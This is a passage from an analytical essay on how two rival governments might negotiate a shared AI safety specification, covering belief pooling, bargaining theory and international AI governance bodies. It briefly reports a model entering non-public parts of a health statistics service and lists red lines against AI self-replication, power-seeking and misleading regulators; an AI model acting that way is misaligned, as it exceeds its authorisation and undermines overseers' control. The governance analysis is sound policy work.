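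Logarithmic pooling has the opposite weakness. If either government gives an outcome zero probability, the pooled probability is also zero, so A could get any laboratory approved by claiming that an outbreak was impossible. Stewart and Ojea Quintana therefore restrict the rule to models that give every outcome a probability above zero.

A credal set can also become too wide to permit anything. If the set admits every combination of inputs, and five disputed inputs each vary by a factor of three, the highest total is 3⁵ = 243 times the lowest. In the earlier example with two disputed inputs, combining A's view of the AI with B's view of the consequences gives 6 in 10,000, four times B's total, although neither government believes that combination. Admitting only complete models avoids this, but it could miss a case in which each government is right about a different input.

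Stewart and Ojea Quintana quote Robert Nau's objection that a union of opinions can only grow as more people join and reflects the least informative opinion among them. They reply that the union is meant to find common ground, which naturally shrinks as more views join, and that evidence should narrow the range. This is a good answer for scientists who can wait, but it is less satisfactory for A, whose laboratory stays closed in the meantime.

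New evidence can even widen the range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose the two governments use a lottery to decide whether a sealed test order is dangerous, so both put the chance at exactly 50 per cent. They then run the order through a detector that A built. A thinks the detector is right 90 per cent of the time. B suspects that A has reversed its output and puts the figure at 10 per cent. If the detector is right with probability r and reports danger, Bayes' rule gives

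0.5r / (0.5r + 0.5(1 − r)) = r

The probability that the order is dangerous now ranges from 10 to 90 per cent. If the detector reports that the order is harmless, the probability is 1 − r, which has the same range. Both governments therefore know before they see the result that it will move their probabilities further apart.

Suppose they had agreed to handle the order only if the upper probability of danger was at most 60 per cent. They could handle it before the test but not after it, whatever the result, so they might prefer not to test. They can avoid this problem by calibrating the detector on orders whose contents both sides know, so that they agree on r before they rely on it.

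### Entry rules, scores and trimming

A and B can weaken the veto by setting conditions for admitting a model. They could require each government to submit a complete model, with data and reasons, before it knows which laboratory the model will be used to assess. They could also exclude any model that gives the actual record a probability below 5 per cent.

Suppose similar laboratories have operated for a combined 500 years without an outbreak. The rule would then exclude very pessimistic models, those that put the yearly probability above about 6 in 1,000, but that threshold is still 60 times the limit. Excluding B's figure of 3 in 10,000 would take about 10,000 laboratory-years without an outbreak.

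Entry rules should also cover predictions other than the disputed figure. Kyburg and Pittarelli, in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and also whether he is an extraterrestrial. A professor's answer to the second question can show that their views on the first deserve no weight, but linear pooling with fixed weights does not take it into account. If B's outbreak model also predicted that half of all hospitals would close next winter, A could fairly challenge it. The test must be the same for both sides, because otherwise they will soon call models unreliable just because the results are inconvenient.

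Another possibility is to let the models earn their weight. After n quiet laboratory-years, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of A's model over B's by about

e^(0.00028 n)

where 0.00028 is the difference between their yearly probabilities. Starting from equal weights, the linear pool falls to the limit after about 3,300 quiet laboratory-years. B would expect about one outbreak in that time, and a single outbreak would multiply the odds in favour of B's model by 15.

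The governments could score the models on more frequent events instead, such as how long hospitals take to report a case in an exercise. Roger Cooke developed a similar method for experts, giving more weight to those who do well on questions with known answers. But a model can predict reporting delays very well and still be wrong about a deliberate attack.

In trimming, the parties drop the least credible models from the set and state how confident they are that the truth lies among the rest. Confidence of 95 per cent is common in science but far too low here, because a 5 per cent chance of having dropped the right model is 500 times the laboratory's limit. As with the flawed arguments that Ord and colleagues considered, the certificate would need an allowance, equal to the chance that a dropped model is right multiplied by the highest probability of harm in any dropped model.

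If the dropped models give a yearly risk as high as 1 in 100, the chance that one of them is right must be below 1 in 1,000 to keep this allowance to a tenth of the limit.

Trimming also brings back the weights that credal sets were meant to avoid. Still, A and B may find it easier to agree that a model is almost certainly wrong than to agree on exact weights for two serious ones. Dalrymple's ARIA plan cites a version of credal sets by Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung in which every distribution carries a weight.

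### When evidence brings the parties together

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two people must assign the same probability to an event if they started with the same probabilities and updated by Bayes' rule, and if their current probabilities for the event are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both people know these probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have learned different things.

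The proof starts from A's information, which divides the possibilities into groups whose members A cannot tell apart. Let C be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. C consists of whole groups, and A gives the event the same probability a in each, so the probability of the event given C is a. The same argument for B shows that it is b. Because A and B started with the same probabilities, they must give the event the same probability given C, so a = b.

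Suppose governments A and B both think there is a 50 per cent chance that untrained people can grow a pathogen. Separate secret trials then move A to 20 per cent and B to 80. If each trusts the other's figure and knows that the trials were independent, both should return to 50. If both trials had led to 20 per cent, both governments should move to about 6, because two trials are stronger evidence than one. In this simple case, the governments can agree by exchanging their probabilities, without revealing the details of their trials.

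If A and B have exchanged their figures for the laboratory and still differ by a factor of 15, at least one of Aumann's assumptions must be false. They may have started from different probabilities, or one may doubt the other's honesty. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence supports only one reasonable opinion, as Elkin and Pettigrew explain. If the same evidence can support several, A and B could share every secret and still reasonably differ.

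Shared evidence can eventually bring different initial probabilities close together. Stewart and Ojea Quintana's *Learning and pooling, pooling and learning* cites a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that this happens if, roughly, neither party rules out anything the other considers possible. For instance, a model with no variable for customers who split their orders will never predict them, however much data it gets. Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't limit how long convergence takes, and A and B need a decision about the laboratory now.

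They must also agree about what the evidence means. Suppose A puts the probability that untrained people can grow the pathogen at 20 per cent and B puts it at 80. A's staff then try to grow it and fail. A thinks this result is four times as likely if untrained people cannot grow it, so A lowers its probability to 6 per cent. B suspects that the staff did not try hard and stays at 80. The trial has widened the gap from 60 percentage points to 74. When A and B agree on a trial's method, they should therefore also write down how likely each result would be under each model.

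## Bargaining when beliefs and interests both differ

Every rule for combining probabilities assumes that governments A and B report what they believe, and both have reasons not to. A earns money from the DNA laboratory and would bear most of the cost of a strict specification. B earns nothing from it but shares the risk of an epidemic. Even if both sincerely accepted a pooled figure of 1.6 in 10,000, A might think the laboratory worth the risk while B did not. They are therefore also negotiating over who gains and who is in danger, and each could misstate its probabilities to get a better deal.

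*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls disagreement over how AI should behave "fundamentally unsolvable" and looks for accepted ways of managing it, such as voting. With only two governments, a vote would usually end in a tie, so A and B have to bargain.

### When a merged model overrules both sides

Averaging the two governments' beliefs, averaging their values and choosing whatever scores best can overrule both governments. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two men who may fight a duel or back down. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so each should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both put their own chance at 85 per cent or more, so both want the duel. But whoever wins, the average of their values is (1 − 5)/2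 = −2, which is worse than the 0 for no duel, so the method rejects the duel.

Forbidding the duel seems sensible, but it breaks the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another if all its members do. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that the conflict is general. They considered groups that choose the option with the highest expected value and meet three conditions:

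- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
- The group never chooses an option if every member would prefer another.

The only rules that satisfy all of these copy the beliefs of a single member, a "dictator".

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, assumed that a group respects unanimous preferences and, like its members, acts as if it had one set of probabilities and one set of values. He did not require the group to combine beliefs and values separately, but some form of dictatorship again follows if the members' beliefs or values are different enough, in a technical sense. If the group must also follow a member who has a preference when the others are indifferent, which is a stronger Pareto principle, no rule works at all. Mongin's 1993 working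 paper gives exceptions, including groups whose members share the same beliefs or the same values. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for a broader, more flexible class of group preferences.

A and B can still sign a treaty despite these theorems, because they can agree to a list of obligations without forming a common view of the world. The theorems matter if the governments want a single AI system to make decisions for both of them, because it would need a way to rank its options.

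One way out is to weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa and his co-authors would make the group follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities involved. The group must then take a weighted combination of its members' beliefs and a separate one of their values. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) also requires the group to learn from evidence by Bayes' rule, and finds that it must then combine values linearly but beliefs geometrically. Linear and geometric pooling of beliefs can give the laboratory opposite verdicts, so A and B would still have to negotiate over which requirement matters more.

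### Agreement for incompatible reasons

When people prefer the same option for different reasons, their agreement is called spurious unanimity. Mongin (2015) named it in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, and argued that such a preference should not bind anyone who judges on behalf of the group. *Philippe Mongin*, a tribute to him, gives the example of two countries that both choose war because each is confident of winning. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who all support a two-thirds rule because each camp believes it has more than two-thirds of the votes.

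A and B could make the same mistake over an emergency switch for the laboratory's AI. Suppose the switch costs each of them 1 unit and a serious fault would cause each a loss of 100. A thinks the chance of a fault is 1 in 1,000 and that the switch would always work. B thinks the chance of a fault is 1 in 10 but that the switch would work only 1 time in 100. Both calculate a benefit of 0.1 units, so both want to leave the switch out. But if B is right about faults and A is right about the switch, the switch is worth 10 units to each of them, ten times its cost.

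Agreeing on a credal set, meaning a set of admissible beliefs, would not prevent spurious consensus. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians share the same credal set but still reach a spurious consensus, because they use the set differently and want different things.

A and B should therefore record their reasons for each clause they both support and each safeguard they both reject. If those reasons conflict, they can test the disputed inputs first. They need not agree on every reason, since governments often sign useful treaties for different purposes.

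### Dividing the gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the negotiation fails. If an agreement is worth u to A and v to B, and no deal is worth a and b to them, Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

(u − a) × (v − b)

as long as both parties gain. The table applies the rule to three specifications with invented payoffs. In the fourth column no deal is worth nothing to either government, and in the fifth B has persuaded A that no deal is worth 3 to B.

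| Specification | Worth to A | Worth to B | Product | Product if B claims 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Loose | 6 | 1 | 6 | Negative; B would refuse |

At first, the middle specification has the largest product of gains. Because the rule multiplies the gains, nobody has to compare A's units with B's. If A measured its payoffs in units a tenth the size, every product would be ten times as large and the ranking would stay the same. Nash showed that his rule is the only one that has this property, treats the parties symmetrically, wastes no possible gain, and makes the same choice when options it did not choose are removed.

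Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the last condition in 1975. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable agreement. The textbook versions of both solutions allow lotteries between agreements, but governments are unlikely to let a lottery decide a safety specification. Without lotteries, equal fractions may be impossible, so a simple substitute is to choose the agreement for which the smaller of the two fractions is largest. In the table, the middle specification gives each government two-thirds of its maximum of 6, so it wins under this rule too.

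The two solutions can select different specifications. Suppose a fourth specification, "fairly loose", is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, and the loose one is worth 10 to A instead of 6. Nash's rule still selects the middle one, whose product of 16 beats 15 for the fairly loose and 10 for the loose. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule selects the fairly loose one, because it gives both governments 50 per cent of their maximum, while the middle one now gives A only 40 per cent. Under their rule, A benefits from the higher value of the loose specification even though neither rule selects it. Some people find this fair, because A is giving up more, but it also gives A a reason to exaggerate how well it could do.

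Both rules require information about what the parties want, as the bargaining solver in the first ARIA plan would have. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes actual bargaining between people from models that predict what they would agree to. According to the paper, actual bargaining matters most in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. A and B could negotiate the main limits themselves and use a model for routine details, although each would want to check how the model represented its interests.

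*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule and the people with a stake in it as voters. It excludes the company that builds the system from the voters because the company already decides what the system will be. If that company is subject to A's laws, A also has influence over the system that its payoffs in the table do not show.

### Why both sides exaggerate

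If B claims that having no deal is worth 3 to it, the result changes from the middle specification to the strict one. A false claim would raise B's payoff from 4 to 6 and lower A's from 4 to 2. Any believable claim above 2 has the same effect. A also has an incentive to exaggerate, although it would have to claim more than about 3.3 to get the loose specification. Switching to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does not help, because B's claim of 3 leads to the strict specification under that rule too.

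B can also exaggerate its fears without mentioning its outside option. Suppose it reports such a high chance of an outbreak that the middle specification seems worth only 2 to B, while the strict one is still worth 6. The products are then 12 for strict and 8 for middle, so the strict one is chosen. Critch (2017) warns of both tactics in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. Exaggerated fears are harder to expose because a probability looks like a scientific judgement, and B's experts may honestly hold a range of views, from which B can pick the most useful.

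If both exaggerate, they may fail to reach a deal. Suppose A claims that having no deal is worth 5 to it, and B claims it is worth 3. Of the three options in the table, only the loose one meets A's claim, and B's claim implies that B would refuse it. The talks fail, although the middle specification would have given each of them 4. Exaggeration is risky, but a government that knows its rival needs a deal may think the risk worth taking.

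### A specification that follows the better forecaster

Differences in belief can also make a better deal possible. Critch gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the robot will see the cake as red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will see green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, both get 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that no robot that gives Alice's and Bob's interests fixed weights can offer both of them 27.

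The general theorem concerns policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Such a policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own model. It must also change the weights on those interests as evidence arrives:

weight on A : weight on B = w × P(evidence under A's model) : (1 − w) × P(evidence under B's model)

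where w is A's starting weight. The calculation is the same as for letting forecasting models earn their weight, but here the better forecaster also gets more of what it wants. The theorem doesn't fix w. A policy that always serves A and ignores B is Pareto-optimal too, so the parties still need something like Nash's solution to choose the starting weights.

Suppose A and B hold regular exercises to see whether hospitals report a simulated outbreak within a week. A's model puts the chance of a prompt report at 80 per cent, and B's puts it at 40 per cent. Every prompt report doubles A's weight relative to B's, and every late one triples B's relative to A's. If the weights start equal, three prompt reports in a row bring them to 8 to 1 in A's favour.

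A treaty could achieve something similar with a specification that tightens or loosens depending on agreed indicators. Suppose A and B agree to run a trial to see whether untrained people can grow a harmless microbe. The strict specification applies if they can, and the loose one applies if they can't. A is 90 per cent sure they can't, and B is 90 per cent sure they can. If the payoffs in the table hold whatever the trial shows, A expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 and B expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Both prefer this to the 4 each would get from the middle specification.

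This agreement is a form of spurious unanimity. No single probability would make both governments prefer it to the middle specification, because A prefers it only if the chance of the loose outcome is above 50 per cent, and B only if it is below 40 per cent. Critch would defend the deal on the grounds that A and B both want it and nobody has to approve it on their behalf. This defence works for sharing a cake, but it is weaker when an epidemic could reach a third country.

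Choosing a good indicator partly answers the objection, because a good indicator bears on the decision in a way that the colour of the cake does not. If nobody manages to grow the microbe in a trial, both governments have reason to worry less about a loose specification. But Critch's weights do not always shift in favour of the safer specification. Suppose A has the gloomier model and still wants the loose specification, perhaps because its hospitals are excellent. If the gloomy forecasts prove right, A's weight rises and the specification loosens as the evidence of danger grows.

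A and B could avoid this by betting on something other than safety. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, has separate layers for preferences, forecasts, resources and liability, which all operate within safety limits that come from outside tests and that no layer can relax. A and B could likewise keep the limit of 1 in 10,000 under both models, and use the forecasts to decide who pays for screening or how much of the laboratory's capacity B may use.

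### Whether the loser would stay

Critch and Russell acknowledge that these contracts work only if the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, looked at how a losing party would see its prospects. Their simulated agent crossed a grid towards one of two goals, each valued by a different party. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one in five would fail.

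In one run, every move succeeded. The agent headed for the second party's goal until it had seen eight successes in a row, then turned towards the first party's goal. Eight successes in a row are about six times as likely under the first party's model as under the second's. The second party's estimate of its future reward stayed high until the turn, then fell sharply. In the other run, the first move failed, which the first party had thought impossible. The first party's weight dropped to zero at once, and that party knew the agent would never reach its goal.

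Desai and colleagues measured only the losing party's expectations, and their simulation did not let either party leave. A government can leave, and it will compare what it still expects from the deal with what it could get outside. If the microbe trial turns out as A predicted, the loose specification gives B a payoff of 1. B has a reason to stay if leaving would give it 0, but not if it has since built its own laboratory and leaving would now give it 2. B may also decide that the trial was rigged, particularly if it still believes its own model. A could foresee this and refuse to sign.

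A and B are more likely to honor a smaller bet. If they replace the loose specification with the fairly loose one, A expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7 and B expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7. Both still do better than with the middle specification, and B now gets 3 if it loses, so it would stay even if having no deal were worth 2 to it. A and B should also cap how far any single result can shift the weights, so neither loses everything over one surprising event. Deposits with a third country could make leaving more expensive, but probably not enough to keep a government in the deal if it thinks its security is at stake.

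### Limiting false reports

Any rule that removes the incentive to lie has a serious drawback. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites a result by Bahel and Sprumont that if a rule respects unanimity and never rewards misreporting beliefs or values, one party or the other dictates the outcome in each possible state of the world. A and B would therefore get the strict or the loose specification, depending on events, but never the middle one. If they want compromises, they have to accept some opportunity for lying and try to make it unprofitable.

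Penalties tied to forecasts are one way to do this. Before the microbe trial, each government could report a probability r that untrained people will succeed, and afterwards pay

k × (r − x)²

where x is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they do not. A government that believes the probability is p but reports r expects to pay k × (r − p)² more than if it had been honest. If B believes 40 per cent and reports 80, the lie costs it 0.16k on average. It could gain 2 units by moving the agreement from the middle specification to the strict one, so k must be above 12.5 to deter it.

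The same penalty is nearly useless for the outbreak. If B believed A's figure of 2 in 100,000 but reported 3 in 10,000, lying would raise B's expected penalty so little that k would have to exceed 25 million to deter it. A logarithmic penalty handles rare events better, but k would still have to be about 9,000. A and B should therefore attach penalties to frequent events, such as trials and reporting exercises, and accept that this leaves some room for exaggeration about the outbreak.

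Public evidence limits how much each side can lie about its outside options, as well as about risks. If B says it would do well without a deal, A can ask what B would do instead and look for signs of it, such as a laboratory under construction. Evidence that only B holds is harder to obtain. Critch suggests that a party might trade some of its weight for the other's information, so A could offer B better terms in return for records that A's experts can check.

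Clauses can also bind the government that proposes them. If B submits a very pessimistic outbreak model, the agreement could apply it to B's laboratories too. This discourages B from exaggerating if it has a large DNA industry, but if it has none, the clause binds only A, just as some arms control counting rules bound only one side.

B could instead pay A for the stricter rule it demands. Suppose the payoffs are in money, and B must pay A 2.5 units to replace the middle specification with the strict one. If the table is accurate, B gains only 2 from the change and will not pay. If B is so afraid that the middle specification is worth only 2 to it, B gains 4 and should accept, and A ends up with 4.5 instead of 4. B's willingness to pay is better evidence of its sincerity than any statement from its experts, but this method works badly between countries of unequal wealth. A rich government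 could pay to shut down a competitor, and a poor one with good reason to be afraid might be unable to afford the safer rule.

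## Existing bodies that could write or test a shared AI specification

No body is publicly known to have a mandate to write a formal world model or safety specification that binds rival governments. If governments A and B wanted help with theirs, they would have to adapt something created for another purpose. The main candidates are two scientific assessments, a network of government testing institutes, a series of private meetings between scientists, and a new dialogue between the United States and China.

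| Body | Who chooses its members | United States and China | Do governments approve the text? | Formal or testable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate an advisory panel; independent experts write | Both took part in 2025; only China backed the 2026 edition | No | None; it reviews evidence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Experts from both; the US government voted against the appointments | No | None; it summarises research |
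| Network of AI safety institutes | Each government sends its own institute | Only the United States is a member | No common procedure | Joint tests of AI models |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | The organisers invite scientists | Scientists from both | No | "Red lines" in ordinary language |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Both | Yes, but each publishes its own account | None published |

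### Two scientific assessments

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind the guaranteed safe AI framework, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. About 30 countries, along with the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominate members of its advisory panel, who comment on drafts. Governments do not approve the text line by line, as they do in the IPCC process. Instead, independent experts write it and decide its final content. If they disagree about something important, they describe the disagreement in the text.

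More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. China, Britain and the European Union, among others, backed it. The US government, which had taken part in the first edition, declined to, but the experts published the report anyway. Under the IPCC's rules, a government with the same doubts could have delayed the summary for days or had sentences removed. But because the US government never approved any of the text, no one can hold it to the report's wording.

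A and B estimate the chance that a dangerous DNA order leads to an outbreak at 2 in 1,000 and 3 in 100. A panel of this kind could help by setting out the evidence for each figure and identifying studies that would narrow the gap. But a range from these experts, like one from the IPCC, would not settle the decision on the laboratory's licence.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and speak only for themselves. No more than two may share a nationality. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel nevertheless includes two American and two Chinese experts.

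The panel's founding resolution limits it to policy-relevant summaries of existing research that do not prescribe policy. Its first report was due for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. With a vote, a single powerful state cannot prevent the panel from working. But the panel has no power over a government that ignores it, and its mandate would not let it choose a probability limit for A and B even if both asked.

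### Testing the same model in several countries

The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to producing shared measurements. Its founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

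The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, a pilot in 2024. They used Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone can download, and tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented details that were not in the text it was given. Although the teams were friendly and tested the same model, the network concluded that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques engineers use to make a model run more efficiently.

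One such technique stores a model's billions of numbers less precisely, so that the model needs fewer chips. The compressed model keeps the original's name but sometimes gives different answers. Two teams can also word the instructions differently, or use different rules to decide which part of a long reply is the answer. None of these choices looks like a disagreement about safety, and a team might not think to mention them.

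In the second exercise, in early 2025, Singapore led a test of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether the models' safeguards held in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards.

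People and a separate AI model both judged the answers, and their judgments sometimes differed. The AI judge's reliability depended on the language and the type of harm. The safeguards also varied between languages, so if a model scores worse in Telugu than in English, it may be less safe in Telugu, the AI judge may be less reliable in Telugu, or the translation may have slightly changed the question's meaning. The teams recommended translations that fit the local culture, clearer guidelines for the human judges and more thorough tests of the AI judge's instructions.

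Chance adds to the differences. If the teams had spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each combination of language and harm would have had 120. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 90 per cent, two teams that each draw their own 120 prompts could get results 7 percentage points apart without either making a mistake.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking ability. The institutes focused more on problems of method than on the models' scores because agent testing was still so new.

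Agents are harder to measure because the tester has to decide how much help and time they get. For example, an agent that succeeds at a hacking task in 20 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. One government could truthfully report 20 per cent and another 67 per cent for the same agent and task. A specification that limits an AI's ability to do something dangerous has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, or each side will choose the settings that suit it.

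In these exercises, as in the trials in which the Group of Scientific Experts practised on earthquakes, nobody's compliance with a treaty depended on the result. The exercises are probably the best model for A and B's early work, but they also show how much remains to be done. A and B had considered a fallback that allowed the AI at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of approving a dangerous order. If that limit applied to each test order, they would need about 30,000 independent orders without a failure to support it with 95 per cent confidence. If a judge wrongly marked 1 safe decision in 100 as dangerous, the measured failure rate would be about a hundred times the limit, even for a system that met it.

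Every founding member except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. Its absence may reflect priorities more than hostility, but the joint work on these methods has gone ahead without either of the two leading AI powers. If A and B wanted to use the network's methods, they would have to repeat the exercises themselves.

### Red lines that scientists can sign

Chinese and Western scientists have met privately since October 2023 through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants include Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Participants sign statements as individuals, so a scientist who disagrees with one can leave their name off it. Governments can't veto the statements and don't have to act on them.

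At their meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. They said no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out serious cyberattacks by itself
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things

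It is encouraging that people from rival countries could agree on this list. It is much nearer to a safety specification than anything in the two scientific assessments, because each item names an outcome to prevent. A verifier still could not use it, because its terms are hard to formalise. Suppose an AI raises a group's chance of building a weapon from 1 per cent to 2 per cent. The chance has doubled, but it has risen by only one percentage point, and the signatories could reasonably disagree about whether that help is "substantial". Similarly, "explicit human approval" could mean that an engineer approves each change to a system, or that one signature covers a year of automatic changes.

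At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, the scientists called for ways to verify that developers respect such limits. A and B could ask this group to write two or three competing formal definitions of one red line, each with examples of what it allows and forbids. The scientists could do this without speaking for their governments, and the governments could then debate specific definitions.

### The US-China dialogue

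American and Chinese officials held one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and began a new series of talks in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (US-China AI dialogue to begin). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the session took place during trade consultations. Combining the AI and trade talks gives AI the attention of powerful officials, who can offer concessions in other areas, but it also means that disputes over tariffs or chips could disrupt the AI talks.

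Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

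The two governments did not settle on a name for the subject. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence", while Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording", without accepting or rejecting the term. Diplomats can use two names for a meeting, but the difference would matter in a specification, because a rule for "super intelligence" might cover only the most powerful systems, while a rule for AI would also cover the simple program that screens orders at A's laboratory.

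"Incident" has no agreed definition either. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether it would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The case would count as an incident if the term covers unauthorised access, but might not if it requires demonstrated harm to people. The article also notes that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

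Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue) that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens to a government that fails to report. The commentary argued that without reports, nobody can collect the cases needed to learn how the risks develop.

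The argument is sound, and it favours a broad definition that includes near misses. Suppose the AI at A's laboratory approves a dangerous order and an employee stops the parcel at the door. No outbreak follows, but the case is evidence about how often the AI makes this mistake. Like test orders, though, such reports would provide little evidence about the figure A and B dispute. A would also have to report its laboratory's failures to a rival that wants the laboratory closed, so it would need some assurance that reporting a failure honestly would not count against it the way concealing one would.

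### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not include such an exchange. It would be a smaller step than a joint test, since each side could describe its methods without learning whether they give the same results.

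Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. On his return, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. UDN reported that both governments had confirmed a separate session of the dialogue for 27 November, but it is unconfirmed whether officials met that day.

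*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?), Gilad Abiri's opinion piece in Caixin on 24 November 2026, suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri was asking for something close to a shared specification, but he was still proposing it as a topic, which indicates that the talks are at an early stage.

The most specific commitment from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. The wording is also loose, since an officer with ten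 seconds to confirm a machine's recommendation would count as involved. Like Boeing's assumption about its pilots, the rule would depend on whether that person could realistically notice a mistake and stop it.

### Shared fears and continuing rivalry

Optimists can point out that both governments worry about AI that helps people hack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and about agents that act beyond anyone's control. Yuyuan Tantian spoke with people on both sides and found them more hopeful about cooperation than they had been a few months earlier. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, gave a practical reason for a hotline. If an AI agent got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would currently have a clear way to assure the other that it was not a deliberate attack. Both would benefit from fixing that, whichever is ahead in AI.

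On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. After the summit, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought the two sides might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

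Agreeing that a catastrophe would be bad for everyone does little to help governments agree on a specification. A and B both want to prevent an outbreak but have disagreed about almost everything else. The evidence from November fits Chan's view better than the optimists'. The US and Chinese governments will discuss common dangers, but neither has publicly offered to let the other influence what its developers may build. An incident channel is still worth having, because it could work without a shared world model and might produce some of the data for one.

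### Rules built into chips

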